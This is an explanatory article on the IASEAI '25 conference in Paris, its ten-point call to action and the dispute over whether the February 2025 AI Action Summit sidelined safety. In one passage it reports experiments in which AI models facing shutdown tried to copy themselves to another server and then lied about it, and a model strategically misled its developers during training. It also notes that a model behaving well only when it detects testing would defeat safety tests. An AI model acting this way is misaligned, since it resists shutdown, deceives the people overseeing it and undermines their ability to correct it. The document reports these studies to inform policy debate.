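# The IASEAI '25 call to action and the dispute over safety at the Paris AI Action Summit

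## From a summit on safety to a summit on action, November 2023 to January 2025

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit that promotes research and policy to make artificial intelligence safe and ethical. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of an AI textbook used at more than 1,500 universities. The association held its first conference, IASEAI '25, in Paris on 6–7 February 2025 and closed it with a ten-point call to action. Three days later, government leaders and company executives met there for the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired. Several conference participants, speaking for themselves, complained that the summit sidelined safety.

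The Paris summit was the third in a series that the British government started in 2023 specifically to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. France continued the series but changed most of its subject matter.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Attendance was capped at 100 people, according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. Participants discussed "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and mainly two of its dangers. One was misuse, for instance by terrorists who want help with a biological weapon. The other was loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

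Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and France, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed "unintended issues of control" among the causes. They also wrote about bias, privacy and the digital divide, and endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The summit's focus was therefore a little broader than both its admirers and its critics tend to remember, although the follow-up work the countries planned was nearly all about frontier risk.

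Part of that work was a scientific review of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, would lead this "State of the Science" report. His team produced an interim version in time for the next summit and the full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. Imane Bello follows the summits for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. She writes in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) that 100 independent experts contributed to the full report and that 30 countries, the OECD, the UN and the EU backed it. Britain also opened the first AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models, and a few companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. France and the French developer Mistral AI took part in the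 session on testing, according to the chair's statement in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, companies promised more than they had at the first. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. The UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sets out the terms. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks, when a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless reduced, and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The wording is strong, but the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds,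 with advice from governments "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed the commitments on the day and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that severe risks could arise if AI gained the ability "to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people or by copying itself and adapting without help. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* lists France and India, the future co-chairs in Paris, as signatories, but not China, which attended the talks. The ministers also planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds for discussion before the French summit. The companies' frameworks and the full scientific report were due by then too.

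The shift away from safety began before Paris. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, pointed out that the Seoul organisers had already dropped the word from their summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core themes alongside safety.

### What France changed

In early 2024 one of President Emmanuel Macron's aides telephoned Anne Bouverot and offered her the unpaid post of special envoy on AI, to prepare the summit. Bouverot had earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s, then run the mobile operators' trade association and a French facial-recognition company. At the time, she was co-chairing the commission that advised the French government on AI strategy.

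The AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) lists the five themes of the official agenda: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. Safety now came under "trust in AI", and the agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. The organisers planned the sessions in parallel, so nobody could attend them all.

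The summit's expected results show its priorities more clearly than its themes do. At the end of January, Bello expected a foundation that would provide developing countries with open-source AI tools, at a cost of €2.5 billion over five years, and 35 "convergence challenges" demonstrating present-day AI in fields such as health care and climate adaptation. She also expected an agreement on AI's environmental impact and a presentation of the International AI Safety Report. Of these, only the report came out of the Bletchley programme. Bouverot wanted governments to pay half the cost of the foundation, with companies and philanthropists splitting the rest. Her other priority was a coalition to standardise how companies measure AI's environmental footprint. The existing data was incomplete. Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, observed that developers often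 do not disclose training times and data centres do not publish how much energy their chips use, so "nobody has all of the numbers".

In interviews before the summit, Bouverot said, "We're broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park." Asked about loss of control, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the British had held their summit at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the world had since moved on to AI's tangible effects. She saw no need for new promises from industry because there were "already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies". The summit would try to make the existing ones compatible with each other and with regulation. She discussed the summit's name in a podcast interview quoted by Neuillé, saying that talk of safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot" and that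 after two summits governments had to show they were not "just meeting to meet".

"No evidence" did not strictly contradict what France had signed in Seoul eight months earlier. The ministers had written about what a *potential* capability *could* do, and a government can sign that while believing that no such capability exists yet. But they had also promised to work on safeguards against it, which is hard to reconcile with an agenda that leaves the subject out. France did not abandon safety altogether, and on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, it announced INESIA, its counterpart to the British AI Safety Institute.

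### The case for a wider agenda

The broader programme was more than a host country's sales pitch. Researchers who had long studied AI's harms had objected to Bletchley's emphasis from the start. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, was at Bletchley and thought its focus on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity) "was really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that this concern "has drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns", and that much of the rhetoric gives policymakers nothing specific to do now. The neglected harms included biased algorithms and disinformation. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had made a similar point in London on the day Bletchley opened. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that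 not existential for him?"

Mitchell's point about usefulness had more force in 2023 than after Seoul, where concern about extreme risks did get governments something specific, if unenforceable. The argument about crowding out is harder to settle. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, offered a reply to it after the Paris summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The UN, the OECD, the G20 and others were already working on AI's wider social effects, he wrote, and Bletchley complemented them by taking up the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or surpasses humans at most intellectual tasks. On that view, a summit that covers everything duplicates the other forums and leaves extreme risks without one. This is a good answer about how institutions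 should divide the work, but a weaker one about attention, since a meeting of world leaders attracts far more of it than an OECD working group.

France also had its own argument about power. According to Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the report of the AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype. The commission suggested that they served to justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI development in the firms that already dominated it, most of them American. It cited a US executive order that required providers of computing infrastructure to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission read this as a way to slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. It preferred to emphasise the risks of concentrated control over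 AI, disruption of jobs and the erasure of languages and cultures.

The general worry is reasonable, because large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. But Pouget noted that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies, which weakens the example. France was not neutral either. It had a would-be national champion in Mistral AI, and both the company and the government had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Pouget found the French message of openness appealing but warned that France would have to persuade other countries that it was doing more than protecting its own industry.

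### The objections before the summit

Russell anticipated this change in a conversation published as *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024). He called Bletchley "a huge success", with serious discussions and governments that "were really listening". Since then, he said, industry had pushed back hard, first against the AI Act and then over the French summit, whose focus companies were trying to shift from safety to public investment in AI's capabilities. He did not say how he knew about the lobbying over the summit, which is much less well documented than the lobbying over the AI Act.

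Russell thought the French had misjudged their own interests, and he used aviation as his example. Boeing persuaded the US government to relax its certification rules and built the 737 Max, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Airbus, which makes extensive use of formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended), fared far better over the same period. France is among the world's leaders in formal verification, so Russell thought it had more to gain from strict rules than from lax ones.

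He wanted the summit to discuss which regulations were achievable. He argued that voluntary standards would not be enough, because a company that ignores a standard on safety testing saves money and releases its product anyway, whereas a message that breaks the internet's technical standards doesn't arrive. He proposed starting with "red lines", things that no AI system may do whatever the benefit, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers who could not guarantee that their systems would stay within those lines would have to wait until they could, as drug makers do.

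By the eve of the summit his tone was sharper. He said people concerned about safety felt that it had "been downgraded", and it looked to him like France's way of announcing that "we want to charge ahead, we're not going to over-regulate". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought the organisers were turning the summit into "a French industry fair".

Bengio objected more gently. He supported the French aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, and did not think it had to displace work on extreme risks. But he disagreed that loss of control was still science fiction, and cited recent experiments. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had placed leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some tried and failed to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes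 lied when the researchers asked about it afterwards. That month Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research also reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training.

The researchers built the scenarios and the copying failed, so these results do not show an AI system escaping anyone's control. Bouverot was right if she meant only that no system had done so in the real world. By December 2024, however, it was wrong to say that there was no evidence bearing on the risk, because the experiments had found some of the behaviour that would make a capable system hard to control.

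The underlying disagreement was about what to do while experts disagree. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a sufficiently grave danger before scientists agree on how likely it is. UN declarations on protecting the environment invoke the principle, and people have also applied it to sensitive science such as human cloning. It is notoriously vague about how grave and how likely a danger must be, but Bengio was asking only for a place on the Paris agenda, which could have coexisted with everything else France had planned. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested combining the two by having countries that received help with AI commit to good safety practice in return, and by getting more companies, especially Chinese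 ones, to sign the Seoul commitments. He also wanted someone to check that signatories kept their word, since commitments without follow-up "might just be empty words".

### The founding of IASEAI

Russell was by then building an organisation. The humanitarian group CDAC Network, which later became an affiliate of IASEAI, traces the association's origin to the months after Bletchley, when momentum towards international cooperation on AI had stalled. A steering committee chaired by Russell first met in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, to create a worldwide civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI, and the association incorporated as a nonprofit in November. The argument over the French agenda had not properly begun when the committee first met, so IASEAI did not start as a protest against Paris. But its two aims, provably safe AI and enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation,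 match what Russell was saying that summer.

The word "ethical" in the association's name also mattered. Mitchell and Luccioni, who study the present-day harms that Bletchley's critics wanted to discuss, later joined a committee of its council.

The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant to the association of $1.85 million for general support, published on 1 February 2025, five days before the conference opened. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a second grant, of $1.95 million, in July 2026. The institute also employed Bello and hosted Russell's breakfast talk, so the summit's critics were more closely connected than their separate affiliations suggest. The association scheduled its conference for 6 and 7 February, the same two days that the French organisers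 had set aside for the summit's official science programme in Saclay, outside Paris.

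## The conference of 6–7 February 2025 and its ten-point call

IASEAI '25 met at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on economic policy. Attendance was free but required an invitation, and people applied by submitting a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to the organisers' announcement in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Everyone else could watch a livestream. CDAC Network writes of "thousands of participants", which presumably includes online viewers.

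The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed the organisation's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker at the conference, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, gave a keynote. On the second day, in the same building, the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. IASEAI wanted rules that went further than this kind of voluntary reporting.

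The conference had more than 40 talks. The keynote speakers included Bengio and three Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke remotely, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Others included Margaret Mitchell, Anca Dragan (head of AI safety at Google DeepMind), Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental harms, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which funds the association.

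The audience was less varied than the list of speakers. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, sent a representative, who wrote in CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, and that the debate had to reach those who were sceptical of regulation. The research firm Forrester wrote in *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* that academics, governments and AI developers attended, but that the businesses that buy AI, which could demand safe products, were "conspicuously absent".

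### The call to action

On the last day the association issued ten points addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public. They came out of the research and discussions of the two days, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by the Toronto research institute on whose advisory board Hinton sits. Published summaries name five of the demands and pass over the rest:

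- recognition of the significance of new developments in AI
- prevention of institutional and social disruption caused by AI
- more publicly funded research
- binding safety standards
- global cooperation

The summaries don't specify which of the three audiences each demand is for, but for some demands it is fairly clear. Only lawmakers can make a standard binding or vote public money for research, and global cooperation is mostly up to governments. Academics and the public could meet only one of the five demands, recognition, without legislation. The demand about disruption sets a goal but, at least in summary, gives no means of reaching it, so it could involve law, money or both.

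Some speakers went further than any of the five. Tegmark wanted governments to prevent AGI, and Mitchell opposed developing fully autonomous agents. Neither position appears in the summaries, and it would be a mistake to attribute either to the association just because a keynote speaker held it.

The request for recognition was contested in Paris that week, although it sounds like the weakest of the five. The summit's special envoy had said there was no evidence of a risk of losing control, and scientists disagreed about what the new systems were. Hinton devoted his keynote, *What Is Understanding?*, to this disagreement. He compared it to the disputes over climate change before scientists reached a consensus. Without a similar consensus on whether AI understands what it processes, he argued, people would misjudge its abilities and its risks.

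Hinton thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do understand. In his account, they hold words as something like "flexible Lego blocks", whose shape adjusts to the words around them, and rebuild a meaning each time instead of storing sentences. He said that critics who call this glorified auto-complete are describing human memory, which also reconstructs the past and sometimes gets the details wrong. The important difference, in his view, is that people pass on knowledge a little at a time through speech, while copies of an AI model can synchronise trillions of bits. If intelligence is largely learning and sharing what one has learned, machines will overtake people, which he called a "very scary conclusion".

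The argument has a gap, since the speed at which copies share what they have learned doesn't settle whether any of them understands it. That speed matters for safety even if none of them does, because a system could become very capable without understanding anything in the human sense.

The available summaries include no demands on the AI Action Summit or criticism of it, although CAIP noted that the call came out just before world leaders arrived. In a statement accompanying the call, Russell said the development of highly capable AI was "likely to be the biggest event in human history" and that the world had to make sure it wasn't the last. He also spoke favourably of the summit, finding hope in the conference and in "the cooperative spirit of the AI Summit series", but wanted governments to turn hope into action soon.

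This makes it hard to describe IASEAI '25 as a counter-summit. Russell was probably being tactful, since he was much sharper with reporters. He was also praising the series as a whole, and may still have thought its third meeting had gone wrong. But the conference was on the OECD's list of events leading up to the summit, and some people attended both. Tegmark, too, was still trying to win over the hosts two days later. He told the news agency AFP that France "has the opportunity to really lead the rest of the world" (The News International, *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*, 2025).

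### Guarantees before release

Russell opened the conference by warning that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but that "we are currently pursuing a third option". He asked the audience to imagine that the whole human race was about to board an aeroplane that had to stay in the air forever and was subject to no safety standards.

Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules afterwards. In Russell's analogy, nobody would survive the crash to investigate it, so all the checking has to happen before boarding. The analogy works only if an AI failure could be that large and irreversible, which Russell's critics doubt. It also assumes that everyone boards at once, whereas companies release AI systems one at a time and have so far been able to correct many faults after release.

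In an AFP interview just before the conference, published by Nukta as *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, Russell said that governments should require either statistical evidence or mathematical proof of safety, in a form that others can inspect. Both are hard to provide. A system that passes *n* independent tests without a failure has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a disaster more frequent than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, all under conditions that resemble real use. The method would not work on a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

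Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem, but someone has to specify precisely what the system must never do and then prove that the network will never do it. Forrester's report described such networks as "entirely opaque", though it also described research into the inner workings of language models as promising. In February 2025, no developer could have offered Russell's guarantee for its best model. If governments had adopted his test, those models would have stayed off the market for some time, a consequence he accepted.

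Benjamin Hilton of Britain's AI Safety Institute presented a less absolute method, the safety case, which high-risk industries already use. A developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and others look for flaws in it. The result is a judgement rather than a proof, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Tegmark spoke about red lines and argued that most of the benefits of AI don't require AGI. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Victoria University of Wellington, summarised the talk for colleagues at home: everyone wants AI for health care and nobody wants robot overlords. The alternative to AGI was "tool AI", meaning systems built for set tasks, without general autonomy. According to Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, Tegmark said that the danger lay in competent AI, whether or not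 it was conscious or evil, and that nobody knew how to control an AGI.

Tegmark wanted the tools to be inspected before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. A drug company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe and wait for an answer, so it can't declare that the drug will inevitably come out next year. He complained that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters had to meet more safety standards than AI developers did.

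The FDA comparison shows that a rich industry can operate under prior approval, but it is less useful for deciding how to test a general-purpose model. A trial can measure whether a drug makes patients better or worse when put to its stated use, but a language model has millions of uses that its developer never listed. Approval before release also comes too late for the danger that worried Tegmark most, since a system that its makers can't control is already dangerous in the laboratory. The comparison with nuclear reactors that he made to AFP on the eve of the summit fits this danger better. Anyone who wants to build a reactor outside Paris must first convince government-appointed experts that they won't lose control of it, and he wanted the same for AI.

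His proposal also depends on whether people turn tools into agents. A program that answers questions becomes close to an agent once a user connects it to a browser and lets it act on its answers, and businesses will pay for that. Regulators would miss this change if the rules only had them inspect the model.

Mitchell told the conference that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed", according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's report. She wanted development to stay within clearly defined and interpretable limits. Her objection depends on how much control people give up, not on how intelligent the system is, so it covers an agent of modest ability that can spend money or delete files. Her position was close to Tegmark's, although she had criticised the focus of the Bletchley summit. Bengio also favoured tightly constrained tools over AGI.

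Forrester found an "overwhelming consensus" among Hinton, Mitchell, Dragan and Bengio that nobody should pursue AGI without knowing how to control it. A developer can accept this consensus and keep working on AGI, believing it will learn to control it along the way. Dragan works for a company that is trying to build AGI. Her keynote discussed how to get there responsibly, but also warned of "a clear technical path to misalignment", meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Tegmark wanted countries to work together to prevent AGI, starting with domestic rules in the United States and China, which he thought were in a "suicide race". He believed that each had a selfish reason to stop, because neither would be able to control AGI, whichever country built it first.

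### Rules before the right standards are known

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and AI, acknowledged an obvious objection to binding standards during the closing panel when she said that we don't yet know which limits and requirements to impose. She said that governments should meanwhile start "laying the groundwork" so that they could act once they knew. She thought they needed to be as inventive about law as companies were about technology, and to move before they had perfect information. According to SCTY's report, she also wanted regulation built into existing legal and economic systems instead of added separately.

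This is hard to reconcile with a demand for binding standards now. If a legislature fixes a standard too early, it will get some of it wrong, and companies will spend money complying with the wrong thing. The two positions are compatible if the law first creates a regulator and a duty to satisfy it, and leaves the technical tests for later. But a regulator with strong powers and unsettled criteria has a lot of discretion, which big companies are well placed to influence, and the French commission on AI had already worried that safety rules would entrench those companies.

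Not all the other panelists sided with Hadfield. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to simple comparisons between AI and purely destructive technologies, since the same AI system can do good and harm. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, answered a common reason for delay by arguing that even an improbable catastrophe deserves serious attention if it is large enough. Ord's point supports spending something on preparation now, but it doesn't establish how much, and a calculation based on such uncertain probabilities can justify almost any figure.

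### Which harms come first

Stiglitz disagreed with Russell about what kind of problem AI poses. Russell considers it largely technical, because engineers don't know how to build a machine that provably stays within limits. Stiglitz thought the main problems were social and political. Companies pursue their own interests, which often differ from society's, and he gave American health care as an example. He said the market's invisible hand often seems invisible because "it's not there". He expected regulation to help but remain imperfect, and concluded that "getting alignment is essentially impossible".

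Stiglitz was talking about firms, while the AI researchers at the conference use "alignment" for machines, but the two problems are connected. A perfectly obedient AI system will mislead people efficiently if the company using it profits from misleading them. Solving Stiglitz's problem wouldn't solve Russell's either, because a public-spirited laboratory could still build an AI system it can't control.

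Stiglitz's own priorities were inequality, within and especially between countries, and the information people rely on. He called trillion-dollar companies "testimony to regulatory failure" and thought one company would probably come to dominate if AI advanced quickly. He considered information a public good that markets supply badly. He wanted rules to separate real from synthetic content and remove harmful material. He also wanted tax and copyright laws under which people would be paid to produce reliable work.

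Ressa said more bluntly that democracies, first the Philippines and now the United States, had begun to elect autocrats because the online information system "rewards lying". She blamed the recommender algorithms that choose what people see, and held the AI researchers in the audience responsible. Philip Chetwynd of AFP called the emergency in news and information "existential", a word that AI safety researchers usually reserve for threats to humanity's survival.

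Crawford spoke about the environment, a topic that SCTY reported was less prominent at the conference. She warned against relying on more efficient models, citing the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. Better roads attract more traffic, and a cheap model like China's DeepSeek, which had alarmed investors the previous month, might lead to more computing overall. She asked regulators to demand a full account of companies' energy sources, emissions and product life cycles, and suggested that the EU could bring climate risks within its AI Act. Her argument is plausible, but whether consumption rises or falls depends on how strongly demand responds to the lower price.

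These differences are not just about whether to focus on present or future harms. Russell told AFP that one of his greatest fears was weapons that decide for themselves whom to attack. He thought the next major war after Ukraine might be fought largely with them. He also thought the UN General Assembly had a good chance of passing a resolution calling for a ban, since more than 100 countries had already declared their opposition to such weapons. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University counted the conference among side events whose discussions of safety took present-day harms seriously. The demand to prevent "institutional and social disruption" is also broad enough for Stiglitz and Ressa to support. None of the five demands in the summaries is specifically about the environment.

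Some of the technical research addressed whose values an AI system should follow, a question relevant to the whole dispute. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a scoring function to their choices and trains the chatbot to score well. Developers usually fit this function with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r* and that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

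Evi Micha pointed out that this amounts to an election, because it merges the preferences of people who disagree. The standard method fails basic principles of voting theory, and she proposed alternatives called "linear social choice". Better voting rules would make the merging fairer, but someone must still choose who votes. Knott, who attended a session on the subject, found it ironic to hear mostly American academics discuss the finer points of democratic method while their own democracy was in such a bad state.

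### The official science days

While IASEAI met at the OECD, the summit's official scientific programme, "AI, Science and Society", took place at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. It was much larger, with 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, according to *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2025). Bouverot was among those who opened it.

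Michael Jordan, a statistician, computer scientist and colleague of Russell's at Berkeley, gave the opening keynote. He called the idea of gathering human knowledge to build an AGI that would save humanity "nonsense", a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream" that made money for the companies selling it. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* reports that he wanted researchers to combine machine learning with economics and to design systems in which many people and machines interact to everyone's benefit.

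Jordan therefore wanted governments to regulate such systems "at the level of their equilibria", the stable outcomes that emerge when companies and users respond to one another, and to leave the underlying algorithms alone. One of his examples was privacy, where people accept some loss in return for a benefit and a regulator can examine the resulting bargain. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, admired the talk but objected in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (McDermid, 2025) that real incidents involve more complicated trade-offs than a game between two parties, and that Jordan's mixture of disciplines lacked safety engineering, sociology and ethics. Jordan's approach also needs an equilibrium to observe, so it suits harms that recur and can be corrected but offers little against a single irreversible failure, which was Russell's main concern.

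Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models would never reach human intelligence by training on text alone. He compared their training data with what a four-year-old has seen. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second, so at 12 waking hours a day a child takes in more than 100 terabytes in four years. LeCun said this was more data than the largest language models are trained on. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one moment of vision closely resembles the next, and a count of raw bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn from them. He proposed instead a system that learns how the physical world works from its senses, remembers, reasons and plans.

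LeCun also dismissed regulation as "medieval", according to Knott. He wanted companies to publish their models openly and feared that rivalry between the United States and China would lead governments to outlaw this. Meta was then giving away its own Llama models, so his position also suited the company. Yet he said future AI would need to be controllable and "safe by design", which Russell also wanted. They disagreed about how soon such systems would arrive and whether the law should force developers to make them safe. A licensing system built around today's language models would burden developers now and might not fit later systems if human-level AI requires inventions that nobody has made. But waiting for the right design before regulating would take too long if human-level AI is close.

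The hosts reported a "consensus" that AGI did not exist and might never exist as classically defined. Across town, Forrester had heard a consensus that nobody should build it without knowing how to control it. The two statements are compatible, but each partly reflects who was invited. The division extended to Hinton's subject. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute said at the science days that language models lack understanding and any notion of truth or intention.

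Some of the other speakers there held views closer to IASEAI's. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, wanted to "go beyond mere AI safety" and design systems that strengthen democracy, an aim that Ressa shared. The official programme also covered frontier risk. McDermid, who had contributed to the International AI Safety Report, heard Bengio present it that week and name the pace of change as his biggest concern. The OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute had scheduled a panel for 7 February, during the science days, on risk thresholds for frontier AI, on which ministers in Seoul had promised proposals.

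## The summit of 10–11 February 2025 and the complaint that it sidelined safety

The AI Action Summit opened at the Grand Palais on Monday 10 February, three days after IASEAI '25 ended. Almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society came on the first day, and world leaders joined on the second, according to the UN programme AI for Good. Knott, who had attended IASEAI '25, thought the summit was "two completely different things": a meeting of government leaders with technology executives and well-known researchers, and "a rather cheesy media event" in an exhibition hall, with low-energy panel discussions. On the second day, thousands of entrepreneurs gathered across town at Station F, a start-up hub. Axios's *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) likened that event to a technology trade show.

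Bouverot told the opening ceremony that it was time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. In another RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh took the opening address as a dismissal of existential risk. Bouverot didn't name any particular risk in the words quoted, but his reading is probably right, since she had already told interviewers that there was no evidence of a risk of losing control. She did warn about the environment in her speech, calling AI's current path unsustainable, according to Milmo's *'Engine of inequality'* (2025).

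The largest announcements were about funding. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, more than 40 times the expected cost of the planned public-interest foundation. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe. Campos and Touzet instead give €58 billion for the Commission's programmes and €150 billion for a separate initiative by European companies. The figures roughly agree if von der Leyen's total included the companies' money.

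The summit also included announcements about safety. Africanews' *Paris AI summit* (2025) describes discussions of software against hate speech and child sexual abuse, and of a shared repository for such tools. The repository is called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that the summit had demoted safety to an afterthought, but he considered ROOST its bright spot because it combined safety with openness. Internet companies use the term "trust and safety" for this kind of work, which protects users from harmful content. The speakers at IASEAI '25 who worried about loss of control wanted protection from the AI system itself.

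### The Paris statement

On 11 February the French presidency's press office issued the summit's non-binding declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with the names of 57 states. The list is numbered to 58 because Estonia appears twice. An undated and presumably later list from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia, which makes 58 states, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Newspapers that reported 60 signatories included those two. The French list also names 15 organisations, including the OECD, which had just hosted IASEAI '25, and Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer.

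The newsletter Transformer obtained a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January and published it in full the week before the summit (Transformer's *Leaked*). The final version is almost identical. The Council of the European Union circulated another version to member states on 7 February, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It differs by a sentence about mapping AI governance, but the paragraph on safety is the same, word for word, in all three versions. France had therefore drafted that paragraph a week before IASEAI '25 opened. The association issued its call to action on 7 February, too late to have much chance of changing it.

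On trust, safety and the earlier summits, the signatories agreed to the following:

- AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. This is one of six priorities.
- A "global reflection" on AI governance should include safety, along with sustainable development, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and several other subjects.
- The benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".
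- They "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in international cooperation on AI safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there.
- They will keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and continue work on transparency.

In diplomatic language, to note a commitment is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. The word "risks" appears once in the statement, in the line about information integrity. The statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, loss of control, AGI, biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also does not mention risk thresholds, on which ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris.

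The rest of the statement is more specific. Nine countries founded a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governance under the United Nations. Nicolas Moës, director of the think tank The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward", but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

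### Two refusals to sign

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the leaders on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: American AI should be the global standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and its growth should benefit workers. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". People remembered his line that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", which appears in the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He thought it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

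The dangers Vance saw in AI came from other governments. He said that buying cheap technology from authoritarian countries meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. He left before the closing address, in which Macron also promised less red tape but said that trustworthy AI needed regulation.

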